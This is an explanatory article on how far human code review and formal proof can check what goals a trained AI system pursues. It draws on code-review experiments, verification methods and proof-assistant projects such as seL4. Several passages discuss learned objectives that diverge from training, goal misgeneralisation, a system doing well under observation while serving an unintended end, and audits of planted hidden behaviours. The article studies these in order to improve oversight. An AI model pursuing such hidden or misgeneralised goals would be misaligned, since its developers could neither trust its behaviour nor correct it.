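# Checking a learned system's goals: the limits of human inspection and of formal proof

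## What it would mean to check a learned system's goals

Checking a learned system's goals means finding out what outcome, if any, a trained AI system's behaviour is organised to bring about, and whether that finding would hold in situations nobody has tried. Most such systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic in which millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the output for each input. The methods for checking goals come from software engineering, where people have spent decades reading programs and proving things about them, and some of the hardest questions come from the philosophy of action, which asks what it means to have a goal. The practical worry is that a system may do well under observation while its behaviour serves an end its developers never intended, and that they will discover this only after putting the system to use.

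### Written programs and trained networks

Someone who writes a program puts each part there for a reason. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, took knowledge of these reasons to be the main product of programming, ahead of the program text. A programmer with this knowledge, which Naur called the theory of the program, can explain which aspect of the world each part deals with, why the part is what it is, and how a new demand would fit in. He held that the text and its documentation never capture all of this. In one of his cases, a group of programmers set out to extend another group's compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. They had the full annotated text, written design discussions and the first group's advice. Several of their major proposals still made no use of facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead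 added patches that would have ruined the design. The first group saw this at once. Naur's cases are recollections from practice, not a controlled study, but they illustrate that even when people wrote the program, having its text is not enough to know what it is for.

Nobody writes the weights of a trained network, so there is no author to ask what they are for. Developers choose the network's general shape, the data and a *training objective*, the score that training pushes the network to improve. For a delivery robot, this might be a reward for each parcel that reaches its recipient. An optimisation procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the score. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that developers design the rules of training and not the specific behaviours that emerge. If a particular weight has the value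 0.37, the only certain explanation is that this value, together with all the others, scored well. The contrast with hand-written software is partly one of degree, since old commercial programs contain plenty of code that no current employee can justify, though somebody once could.

The objective used to train a system is distinct from whatever the finished system pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave this distinction its usual form. In the paper's terms, a designer optimises a bottle cap by searching for a shape that keeps water in the bottle, but the cap runs no search and so does not optimise for anything. Many networks are like the cap, and an image classifier, for instance, need not have any goal. Other networks might run a search of their own, comparing possible plans by some internal standard,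 known in the paper as the mesa-objective. The broader term *learned objective* covers any outcome that a trained network's behaviour is organised to bring about, whether or not an explicit search does the organising.

A learned objective need not match the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent rewarded during training for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score during training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go competently to either. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, makes the general point that the two objectives only have to agree on the training data. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a network goes on to pursue the wrong objective with its skills intact.

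### What a formal check needs

Software engineers have an exact idea of what it is to check a system. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the standard procedure as one with three inputs:

- *S*, a model of the system;
- *E*, a model of the environment in which the system runs;
- *Φ*, the property that the system should have.

A verifier takes all three and returns yes or no: the system has the property in that environment, or it does not. With a no there usually comes a counterexample, a particular run in which the system violates the property. Φ is the *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. *Formal verification*, in the strict sense, is a mathematical proof that the system meets the specification on every input the specification covers. (Seshia and colleagues use the term more loosely, and also count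 methods that merely hunt for violations of a formal specification.)

A proof of this sort cannot show that the specification says what people want. Engineers call checking that *validation*. In NASA's engineering guidance, verification shows that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation shows that it does its intended job in its intended setting. Suppose the specification for a hospital's delivery robot caps its speed at 2 metres per second. A proof could show that the robot never goes faster, but the people who run the hospital would have to judge whether that is slow enough for a corridor full of patients on crutches.

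Each of the three inputs becomes harder to supply when part of the system is a trained network. Seshia and colleagues observe that engineers who verify conventional software or circuits know S exactly, because they have the source code or the circuit design. Once training stops, developers know a network just as exactly, because every weight is recorded, but they lack a simpler description of it in which a verifier can state the property and finish the proof. If the system goes on learning in use, S also changes after the check. As for E, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even list the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. The usual remedy is to let the environment model include more behaviour than can really occur, but they say that in traffic this would overwhelm engineers with false alarms.

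The hardest part is specifying the property Φ. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a human being in terms of pixels, so nobody can write a formal specification for a component that tells humans from other objects in a camera image. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. This works because distance is a physical quantity. It is much less clear how to write Φ for a property such as "this system is trying to deliver parcels".

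### Three claims about a delivery robot

Take a robot whose controlling network learned in a dozen office buildings to carry parcels to the right desks. Someone might want to check any of these claims:

1. On a stated set of inputs, the robot never exceeds 2 metres per second.
2. This part of the network computes the distance to the target.
3. The robot is trying to deliver parcels, and would still try in a new building.

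The speed claim is about behaviour on a set of inputs. The set may be a list, as in a test suite, or everything that meets a written condition, such as all sensor readings within certain ranges. Tests can only sample the second kind of set, but a proof can cover all of it, even if it is infinite. Either way, someone has chosen in advance which inputs the claim covers. The claim also doesn't specify the robot's purpose, so a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies it.

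The claim about distance is about mechanism, so testing it is a task for *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it produces while running) into parts a person can understand. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the aim as translating a network's inner computations into human-understandable algorithms, and makes the common comparison to recovering the logic of a compiled program. To test the claim about the robot, a researcher could first check whether activity in the supposed part tracks the measured distance, then alter that activity and see whether the robot acts as if the target were nearer or farther. The approach assumes that networks contain such parts. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative, without an agreed formal definition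 of a mechanistic description.

Even a correct account of this mechanism would not be enough to determine the robot's goal. A robot that approaches its targets and one that avoids them could use the same distance calculation. The target might be the recipient's desk, or it might be a yellow mark on the floor if every desk in the training buildings happened to have one beside it.

The claim about trying has a different logical form. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats a goal as a state that orients behaviour towards what is likely to achieve it and away from what is not. "Deliver the parcel" names an outcome, and the movements that produce it differ from one building to the next. Saying that the robot has this goal therefore means that its movements would change as needed to deliver the parcel in different buildings, including ones not yet designed. The claim need not imply that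 the robot has experiences or wishes.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea by defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit fits the definition, since it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, even if it is exactly the right size, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

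Their worked example is a mouse on a row of three squares, starting in the middle. It chooses left or right, and ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. A mouse that goes right might be after the cheese or might always go right, and watching it for longer in the same set-up would not show which. So the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn of the change over repeated trials. The odds are now reversed, and a cheese-seeking mouse will switch to the left.

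This definition is awkward for trained networks. A thermostat alone is not an agent under it, because the thermostat would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test, because its designers would have built it differently if the heater had cooled the room. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most networks trained by reward. The weights are frozen once training ends, so the network generally will not adapt to a change in what its actions do. A robot with frozen weights can still turn a different way when its camera shows a different corridor, because a fixed rule can map different images to different actions. Whether that rule is flexible enough to count as a goal depends on the network. One that plans routes from a map has a better claim to a goal than one that has stored a turn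 for every corridor it saw in training.

Trying is also different from succeeding. A robot stuck behind a locked door may have been trying to deliver its parcel, and a robot that arrives may have been following yellow marks. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this is a problem for definitions that look only at behaviour. If a maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any for a mouse, and an observer cannot tell it from a search for cheese. They add that the goal can be described more or less finely, since the mouse could be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Looking inside the system does not remove the problem, because whoever labels an internal state must also decide how finely to describe the goal. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that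 a measurement only shows how well a chosen formal model fits the system.

That conclusion seems too strong for the purpose of checking a system's goals. Developers can test whether a system's goal is "go to the recipient" or "go to the yellow mark" by watching it in a building whose marks are in the wrong places, since the two goals predict different journeys there. They can do this even though there may be no fact that separates "deliver parcels" from every slightly different goal one could phrase. Part of the objection still stands, because a person has to think of the yellow mark first. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites related formal results showing that what an observer can infer about goals from behaviour is strictly limited when conditions shift away from those of training, or when the system's internal picture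 of the world is inaccurate.

More recent work tries to define goals in a way that lets researchers look for them inside a network. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal by its function, as a state that is present before the action begins (pre-commitment), allows different means in different surroundings (plasticity), and lasts while the action is under way (persistence). The paper applies this definition to language models that write code, where a typical sub-goal is merging two sorted halves of a list. The user's prompt sets out these steps, so they are quite different from an aim that training has left in the network. The paper also sets aside another sense of persistence, holding to a goal despite obstacles, and reports that models of the size it studied do not robustly show it. The claim about the delivery robot needs that sense too, because the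 robot would meet many new obstacles in a new building.

### What "human-checkable" requires

A claim is *human-checkable* if a person can examine either the system itself or a smaller object that can stand in for it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called the strictest form of direct examination simulatability. It requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton granted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought that human limits allowed it to vary by only a few orders of magnitude.

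Current networks are far outside that range. The main model in Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiments has about 32 billion weights, and producing a single token (a word or a piece of one) takes roughly one multiplication for each. A person doing one multiplication per second, nonstop, would need about a thousand years to produce one token. Even simpler types of model can be too large to follow, and Lipton pointed out that a deep decision tree or a very long list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He listed a weaker standard, decomposability, which requires each part to have an intuitive explanation even if nobody can understand the whole model at once. Some researchers train networks with most weights at zero to make this easier. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, keeping such networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of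 nonzero weights remains a challenge, and the sparsity reduces their capability.

The alternative is to examine a stand-in, such as the statement of a theorem. A proof assistant is software that checks a proof step by step, so a person can leave the proof to it and read only the statement, which may be a page long when the program is thousands of lines. The reader still has to validate the statement by judging whether it is the right thing to prove.

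Another candidate is an explanation in ordinary language or a diagram of the network's parts. No proof shows that either one matches the network, so the match has to be tested. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes a test for explanations that language models give of their own answers. A person sees one input, the model's output and its explanation, and then predicts the output on other inputs. A good explanation lets the person make correct predictions about many new inputs. If the explanation for the robot's left turn is that the recipient's office was on the left, the person should predict a right turn when the office is on the right. The test is sensible, but it leaves out inputs that nobody thought to try, and claims about goals are weakest for those inputs.

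How far anyone can meet these conditions is partly an empirical question and partly a mathematical one. Experiments and field studies of people reading code measure how well direct examination works. Case reports of software proved correct show what a theorem statement can replace and how much effort that takes. Theorems limit what any verifier or observer can establish, while competitions between network verifiers show which properties current tools can prove or disprove, and for which networks. Proofs drawn from reverse-engineered networks test whether understanding a mechanism reduces the work a proof requires. The evidence on goals themselves comes from training experiments in which researchers arrange for the learned objective to differ from the intended one, and from audits of models with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour.

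These kinds of evidence need separate treatment because success with one does not imply success with another. A proof that the robot keeps to its speed limit can be indisputable without showing anything about the robot's goal. An audit that finds a planted goal does provide direct evidence about goals, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the next model.

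## Experiments and field studies on people checking code

Anyone who checks a program by reading it depends on *working memory*, the limited capacity to hold and combine items while thinking. Suppose one function in a payroll program returns working time in minutes, and another, two files away, multiplies that number by an hourly wage. Each function looks correct by itself. To notice the mistake, the reader has to have the unit in mind while reading the multiplication.

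### How much a reader can hold in mind

Estimates of how many items working memory can hold depend partly on the task. Miller (1956) suggested seven, plus or minus two, after observing that people can repeat back a list of about seven digits or words. Cowan (2001) put the limit nearer four. He argued that people who recall seven items are usually rehearsing the list silently or grouping its items, and that they manage only three to five when experimenters prevent this.

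Both men counted *chunks*. A chunk is anything the person already knows as a unit. Most readers of English see "BBCNASAUN" as three chunks, but someone who doesn't know the abbreviations sees nine letters. Similarly, an experienced programmer can take in a familiar loop that finds the largest number in a list as a single item, where a beginner sees five or six. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, cite recordings of electrical brain activity in which more experienced participants showed a lower mental load while working out what code did.

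Psychologists still dispute whether working memory has a fixed number of slots or is a resource that people can spread over more items, remembering each less precisely. For checking code, the bigger difficulty is that what counts as a chunk depends on the reader. Nobody can tell from a program alone how many chunks a particular person will need to hold it in memory, so neither the estimate of seven nor that of four gives a maximum length for a program that people can check.

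A simple calculation shows why checking can become harder much faster than programs become longer. If any two parts of a program might interact badly, a program with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to consider. Ten parts make 45 pairs, and 100 parts make 4,950, which is 110 times as many. Some mistakes arise only when three parts interact, and the number of possible triples rises from 120 for ten parts to 161,700 for 100.

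Real programs are easier to check than this because programmers deliberately design them so that most parts never interact. Dividing the same 100 parts into ten modules of ten, which interact only through declared interfaces, leaves 450 pairs of parts inside modules and 45 pairs of modules, or 495 in all, a tenth of the original number. This reduction holds only if nothing passes between modules except through the interfaces, and a person or a tool has to check that too.

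### Finding planted mistakes

Baum and colleagues tested whether working memory affects code review, in which developers read a colleague's change before it joins the main program. Fifty people completed the experiment, 46 of them professional developers. They worked in a web browser on code from jEdit, an open-source text editor to which none of them had contributed. Each person reviewed one small change and then two large ones in random order. The changes contained 22 mistakes in total, a few of them original and the rest planted by the researchers.

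Six of the 22 were *delocalised defects*, faults that are hard or impossible to find without combining knowledge of several parts of the program. The small change, which lets users rearrange the columns of a table, contained one. One file defines a method that expects a column's old position followed by its new one. Another file calls the method with the new position first, so a reader can see the fault only by comparing the two files.

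After the reviews, 45 of the participants took a standard memory test. They saw between three and seven letters, solved a sum after each one, and then recalled the letters in order. The researchers compared the scores with the number of defects each person had found, using Kendall's τ, a measure that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.24 for delocalised defects and −0.01 for the other defects. A τ of 0.24 means roughly that, if two reviewers differ on both measures, the one with the higher memory score found more delocalised defects a little over 60% of the time.

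Baum and colleagues call this association "moderate" in the abstract and "rather small" in the results section. The second description seems better. They interpret their scatter plot as showing that a high memory score is necessary but not sufficient for finding many delocalised defects. The time a person spent was a stronger predictor than memory. In a simple regression, each additional 15 minutes across the reviews was associated with about one more defect found. As the researchers acknowledge, these results do not show that memory causes better reviewing, because nobody can assign people a larger working memory.

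The size of the change mattered more clearly:

| Change | Lines shown | Separate parts | Defects | Average found | Average minutes | Lines per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.76 (59%) | 8.5 | about 220 |
| Large A | 490 | 15 | 9 | 3.16 (35%) | 23.9 | about 1,230 |
| Large B | 233 | 21 | 10 | 3.50 (35%) | 26.9 | about 520 |

These percentages mix easy and hard defects, so Baum and colleagues also compared defects of one type, calls that pass their arguments in the wrong order. The small change contained one, which reviewers found in 38 of 50 reviews (76%). Change A contained two. Of the 25 people whose first large review was change A, nine (36%) found one and eight (32%) found the other.

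Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign that the increase in size affected people with low memory scores most, as would be expected if the large changes had overloaded people's memories. Fast reading may be another explanation. The usual advice for formal code inspections is to read no more than about 200 lines an hour. People kept close to that on the small change and went about six times as fast on change A. Some of the speed was reasonable, because much of change A was code that had moved from one place to another, but people who skim will miss things however good their memory is. The researchers could not tell whether their participants were overloaded or had decided to put in less effort.

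Delocalised defects were harder to find in change B, where reviewers found 21% of them on average and 41% of the others, but not in change A, where they found 35% of each. Each change had only two or three delocalised defects, so a single easy one could change the average considerably. The experiment therefore supports a link between memory and finding delocalised defects, but does not establish how much harder they are to find in general.

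Reviewing would have been harder than it is at work because the participants did not know the code, could not discuss it with its author and saw only the changed methods. Other features of the set-up made the results look better. Of the 92 people who submitted at least the small review, 37 gave up during the large ones, and they had on average done worse on the small change than those who stayed. The changes also had far more defects than an ordinary one, and everyone had instructions to look for them.

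### Where in a change people look

A reviewer's attention also varies from one part of a change to another. Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. Baum and colleagues had proposed that a better order would keep related parts together and give readers information before they need it, so that they wouldn't have to remember code they only half understood. To test this, they gave participants either one of the best and one of the worst orders by these principles, or two orders that differed less. The median was 10.1 defects found per hour with the better orders and 7.0 with the worse. The averages were much closer, at 9.9 and 9.1, and no comparison reached statistical significance. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants but ended with 50, so the result is inconclusive.

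In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied whether code reviewers pay less attention to a file merely because it comes later in the list. They collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. A pull request is a package of proposed changes that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main program. Only about one in eight of the pull requests had received any review comment from a person. Files nearer the top of the list drew more comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. The correlation between position and comments was modest, at −0.20.

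Comments don't reliably show how much attention a file received, since a file without any may have no faults. So Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment, which produced usable reviews from 106 participants. Everyone reviewed the same five short files. The researchers had planted one mistake in the first file and an unrelated one in the last, and they swapped these two files for about half the participants.

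One of the mistakes was in a shop's discount rule. A comment in the code said that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code tested for levels *above* 2 and so gave level-2 customers no discount. When the file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) noticed the mistake, and when it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did. The odds of finding it (the number who found it divided by the number who did not) fell by 64%, from 1.55 to 0.56.

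The other mistake was a missing "break" statement, which added a second shipping surcharge to parcels sent to the United Kingdom. It was found by 52% of participants when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last. Chance could easily produce that gap, and Fregnan and colleagues report no significant effect, though an experiment of this size could have missed a small one. File position therefore matters for some mistakes and may not matter for others, but two mistakes are too few to show which kinds it affects.

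Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. When the researchers asked them afterwards whether a file's position had affected their chances of finding each mistake, 73% said no for the discount mistake and 76% for the missing "break". A reviewer's sense of having read everything with equal care therefore seems to be poor evidence that they did.

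Two papers from 2026 extend this work to larger samples. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects to see whether files in later positions went on to have more bugs. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to modify it did so in a bug-fixing commit, which they recognised by words such as "fix" and "error". By that measure, 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position had a hidden bug.

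The difference is statistically solid and very small. Position and bugs had a correlation of 0.02, where 1 would be perfect. The measure is also crude, as one can see from its verdict that more than half of all the files were faulty. And a file can be thirtieth only in a change with at least 30 files, so some of the rise may come from big changes being risky in themselves. (Rahman and colleagues describe the earlier experiment as finding a 64% difference in the likelihood of detection. The 64% refers to odds, and to only one of the two mistakes.)

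They also found that each additional file in a pull request lowered by 8.7% the odds that any given file would receive a comment. Yet files that had received comments were, if anything, slightly more likely to need a bug fix later, presumably because reviewers comment on complicated code, which breaks more often. A long discussion of a file doesn't guarantee that anyone found what was wrong with it.

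*Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers. Only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best, and 63.9% were concerned that it might make them miss bugs. In the experiment, by contrast, most people denied that position had affected them. Both results can be true, because people more easily believe that a tool misleads reviewers in general than that it has just misled them. The survey recorded opinions, so it cannot show how many bugs people miss.

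### Checklists and smaller changes

If memory and attention limit reviewers, help with managing them should improve results. One experiment tested this with checklists, using the same three jEdit changes as Baum and colleagues. The researchers hired 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India and divided them into three groups. One group received no guidance, another had an 18-item checklist beside the code, and the third used a guided version that took them through the relevant items for each class and method in turn.

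All three groups found few defects, averaging 12.5% in the small change, 7.5% in change A and 2.4% in change B, compared with 59%, 35% and 35% among Baum and colleagues' participants. Most of the developers did not regularly review code, and many had already worked more than eight hours that day. Because they found so few defects, differences between the groups were hard to detect. The ordinary checklist seemed to help on change B, the most complicated of the three. The guided version seemed to help on the small change, but that advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for factors such as stress and hours worked. There were weak signs that it hurt performance on change A, and it took people half an hour longer.

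Developers who reported a higher mental load on the small change found more defects in it. The researchers had expected the reverse, on the theory that load uses up a scarce capacity. Their explanation is that these reviews were difficult for inexperienced people, and only those who made a real effort found anything. The difference between the two experiments may be more important. The code was identical, but the share of defects that people found in change B differed by a factor of more than ten, so figures like 35% describe how particular readers did on a particular day rather than a fixed level of human ability.

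Another remedy is to split large changes into smaller ones. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested this with 28 developers and students who reviewed changes to a small arcade game of about 3,000 lines. Half received two unrelated pieces of work in one pull request, and the other half received them separately. Those with separate pieces reported fewer false defects, but they did not find more real ones or better understand the reason for the changes.

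This may look inconsistent with the large effect of size in Baum and colleagues' experiment, but the comparison is different. They compared 31 lines with several hundred, while di Biase and colleagues kept the total the same and changed only the packaging. Reviewers who receive two small changes in place of one large one still have just as much to read. (With 14 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate improvement.)

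### Review in working organisations

Outside the laboratory, code review often has purposes besides finding bugs. Fregnan and colleagues cite studies at Microsoft and Google in which review also spread knowledge of the code through a team. *Does Order Matter?* cites a finding that 75% of the defects reviewers catch make code harder to maintain or extend without affecting what it currently does. Comments on such defects are valuable, but they concern how the program is written. Knowing that colleagues reviewed a program therefore gives less assurance that it won't do something unexpected than the word "reviewed" might suggest.

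The amount of code awaiting review has grown fast because AI systems now write much of it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied this change at one mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI coding tools to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Staff nearly doubled it in the tenth month, and by then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

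He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept rising as developers gained experience. Working more days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not merely split the same work into smaller pull requests. The researchers are confident that the tools raised output, but less sure by how much, because developers chose when to adopt them.

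Review did not keep up, and each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment. If the findings on size and speed apply here, reviewers would miss the most under these conditions.

Yet the company saw no obvious deterioration. Developers did not have to undo merged changes more often, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people no longer did, or perhaps human review had never prevented many failures of this sort. The damage may also take longer to appear than the study lasted. The records cannot separate these explanations, and they leave out any flaw that nobody noticed.

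The companies that build the most advanced AI systems face the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in leading open-source AI projects, code output has grown while the number of human review comments per line has fallen, and that this number is far lower for code from automated accounts. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One person's remark does not establish what a whole company does, but Selsam could read that code if he chose to, which suggests that people may stop checking well before they reach the limit of what they can check.

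Bodkin and colleagues add that heavy use of AI may weaken people's ability to check code. They cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who had AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster.

### From program code to network weights

Reading a large network's weights would take one person far too long, even without doing any of the arithmetic. A person who read one weight every second, without sleep, would need about 2,200 years to read a language model with 70 billion weights. Ten thousand people could divide the weights and finish in 81 days of nonstop reading. But each person would have seen seven million numbers and still have no idea what any one of those numbers did, because a single weight's effect depends on the numbers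 that reach it from the rest of the network.

The experiments found that professionals miss two thirds of the mistakes in a few hundred lines of code, but this is weak evidence that people cannot judge a network with billions of weights. That conclusion may well be true, but the experiments cover changes of only 31 to 490 lines and give no basis for projecting the results to an object a hundred million times as large. The task was also different, because the reviewers always had some account of what the code was meant to do, and a defect was a departure from that account. For example, the comment above the discount rule stated which customers should get 10% off. A network has no comments describing its intended goal, and a network with the wrong goal need not contain anything that looks like a mistake.

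Of these experiments, the one by Baum and colleagues came closest to asking people to judge a purpose. After each review, participants answered questions that tested how well they had understood the change. After the large reviews, they answered between 57% and 67% correctly, depending on the order in which they had read the parts. The questions were about what a piece of code does, and none of the studies asked participants to judge whether a system would pursue the same outcome in a new setting.

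The experiments may also understate how well engineers catch mistakes, because they put one person in front of a screen with few aids, and engineers do not normally rely on that. If one reviewer has a 36% chance of spotting the discount mistake, there is a 74% chance that at least one of three independent reviewers will spot it. The benefit of a team is likely to be smaller in practice, because a mistake that is hard for one person tends to be hard for the others, and all three may see the same file last.

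Tools can do even better by removing the need to remember anything. The swapped column positions escaped notice because both were plain integers. If the programmer had declared "old position" and "new position" as different types, the compiler would have rejected the call, and nobody would have had to compare the two files. Machine-checked proof goes much further, because it lets people read a theorem instead of the program.

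All these aids work on programs that people have already divided into parts with names and stated purposes. A person can reason about such a program while holding only four or seven chunks in mind, provided each chunk stands for something large and dependable. Networks are at a disadvantage because researchers have to discover the parts after training, name them, and then show that the names fit. If they could do that well, 70 billion weights would be no more of an obstacle to working memory than a laptop's transistors are to someone writing software for it. Otherwise, even a small network may be too hard for a careful reader to understand.

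Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question AI researchers about their work, without AI assistance, and to halt the work if the people responsible cannot explain it. The team would have to show a thorough understanding of a project's architecture, its design and how its code behaves, but only a "limited" understanding of the inside of the trained model and the causes of its behaviour. The researchers would not need to understand these better than the rest of the industry does.

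## Software proved correct with proof assistants

People who use a proof assistant write definitions, state theorems about them and construct proofs for the assistant to check. Isabelle, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Lean are widely used examples. A theorem about a program usually has the form "for every input that meets condition *P*, the output meets condition *Q*". Unlike code review, the check is not affected by fatigue or by losing track of other files. However, someone still has to produce the proof and judge whether the theorem is worth proving.

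### How the checking works

Sorting a list of numbers is a common first exercise with a proof assistant. The user begins by writing definitions, such as that a list is in order if no number is larger than the next. The program is also a definition. Insertion sort sets the first number aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and puts the number back in front of the first one that is at least as large. The theorem can be stated in one line: for every list *x*, sort(*x*) is in order.

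The proof is by induction on the length of the list. An empty list comes out empty, so it contains no pair of numbers in the wrong order. For a longer list, we assume that the program correctly sorts any list with one number fewer. The rest of the list is then in order, and it remains to prove that putting the first number back in the chosen place keeps the list in order. A mathematician writing for colleagues would stop about there, but the proof assistant needs every remaining step, including the rule that *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c* imply *a* ≤ *c*.

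Users do not write out all these steps. They give commands called tactics, such as "use induction on this list", and the software fills in the detail. Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs, and a language model can also fill in the steps. Mistakes by either do little harm, because the *kernel*, a comparatively small program that contains the basic rules of the logic, accepts a proof only if each step follows one of those rules. A faulty tactic wastes the user's time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel is also faulty.

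In Dafny and Verus, two verification tools that appear in recent studies of AI, programmers write the conditions a program must meet beside its code, and an automatic solver looks for the proof. Programmers add hints where the solver gets stuck. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the solver, which is far larger than a proof assistant's kernel.

### A theorem that is too weak

The theorem about insertion sort is true, but it doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input. As Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck*, a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The kernel would accept a proof of the theorem for that program too.

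The specification must therefore also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with every number occurring exactly as often as it does in the input. If it required only that the same numbers appear, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. With both conditions, each list of numbers has exactly one correct output.

A program that meets both conditions may still not do everything the user wants. Someone who sorts customer records by surname may expect two customers called Smith to stay in their previous order, but the conditions allow either order. They also don't limit the running time or rule out sending a copy of the list to a stranger. Somebody has to think of each of these requirements before it can be added.

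### What people still have to read

Anyone who relies on a theorem has to read both its statement and all the definitions behind it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that shows why. The task calls for a program that adds two binary numbers, stored as lists of 0s and 1s, and the specification requires the value of the output to equal the sum of the values of the inputs. "Value" is defined so that the first digit counts for 1, the second for 2 and the third for 4. The list 110 therefore has the value 3, though most people would read it as 6. A program correctly proved to meet this specification would give wrong sums to anyone who wrote numbers in the usual order.

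The reader also has to know what the proof assumes. Lean users can leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry" and carry on. They can also add axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. One false axiom, such as 0 = 1, is enough to prove every theorem. Someone therefore has to check the axioms on which a theorem depends, which is quick because Lean can list them.

The claim also depends on a *trusted base*, everything that must be correct, without proof, for the claim to hold when the program runs. Lecture slides from the University of Washington list the trusted base for Verdi, a framework for verified distributed systems (groups of computers that cooperate over a network). It consists of Coq, OCaml (the language into which Verdi translates the verified program), the operating system, and a "shim", a thin layer of ordinary code that connects the verified program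 to the network and the disk. The hardware also belongs in the trusted base.

### An operating-system kernel and a compiler

The best-known large example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a small operating-system core that controls memory and lets programs communicate. (It is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel.) In 2009 its developers announced a proof that the C code does only what a more abstract description of the kernel allows. This implies, among other things, that the kernel never crashes if the proof's assumptions hold.

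According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of C that run when the machine starts. People wrote the proof by hand in 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 27 for each verified line of C. Design, implementation and verification took about 25 person-years. About twelve of those went into verifying the kernel itself, and most of the rest went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

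No member of the team could keep the whole proof in mind. This did not limit the size of the result, because the members could divide the proof among themselves and use Isabelle to check that the pieces fit together.

The first version of the seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked as intended. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe how they later proved that the machine code correctly implements the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler, and that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may access what. The seL4 project still runs tests, partly because the proof assumes that some of the kernel's code is correct.

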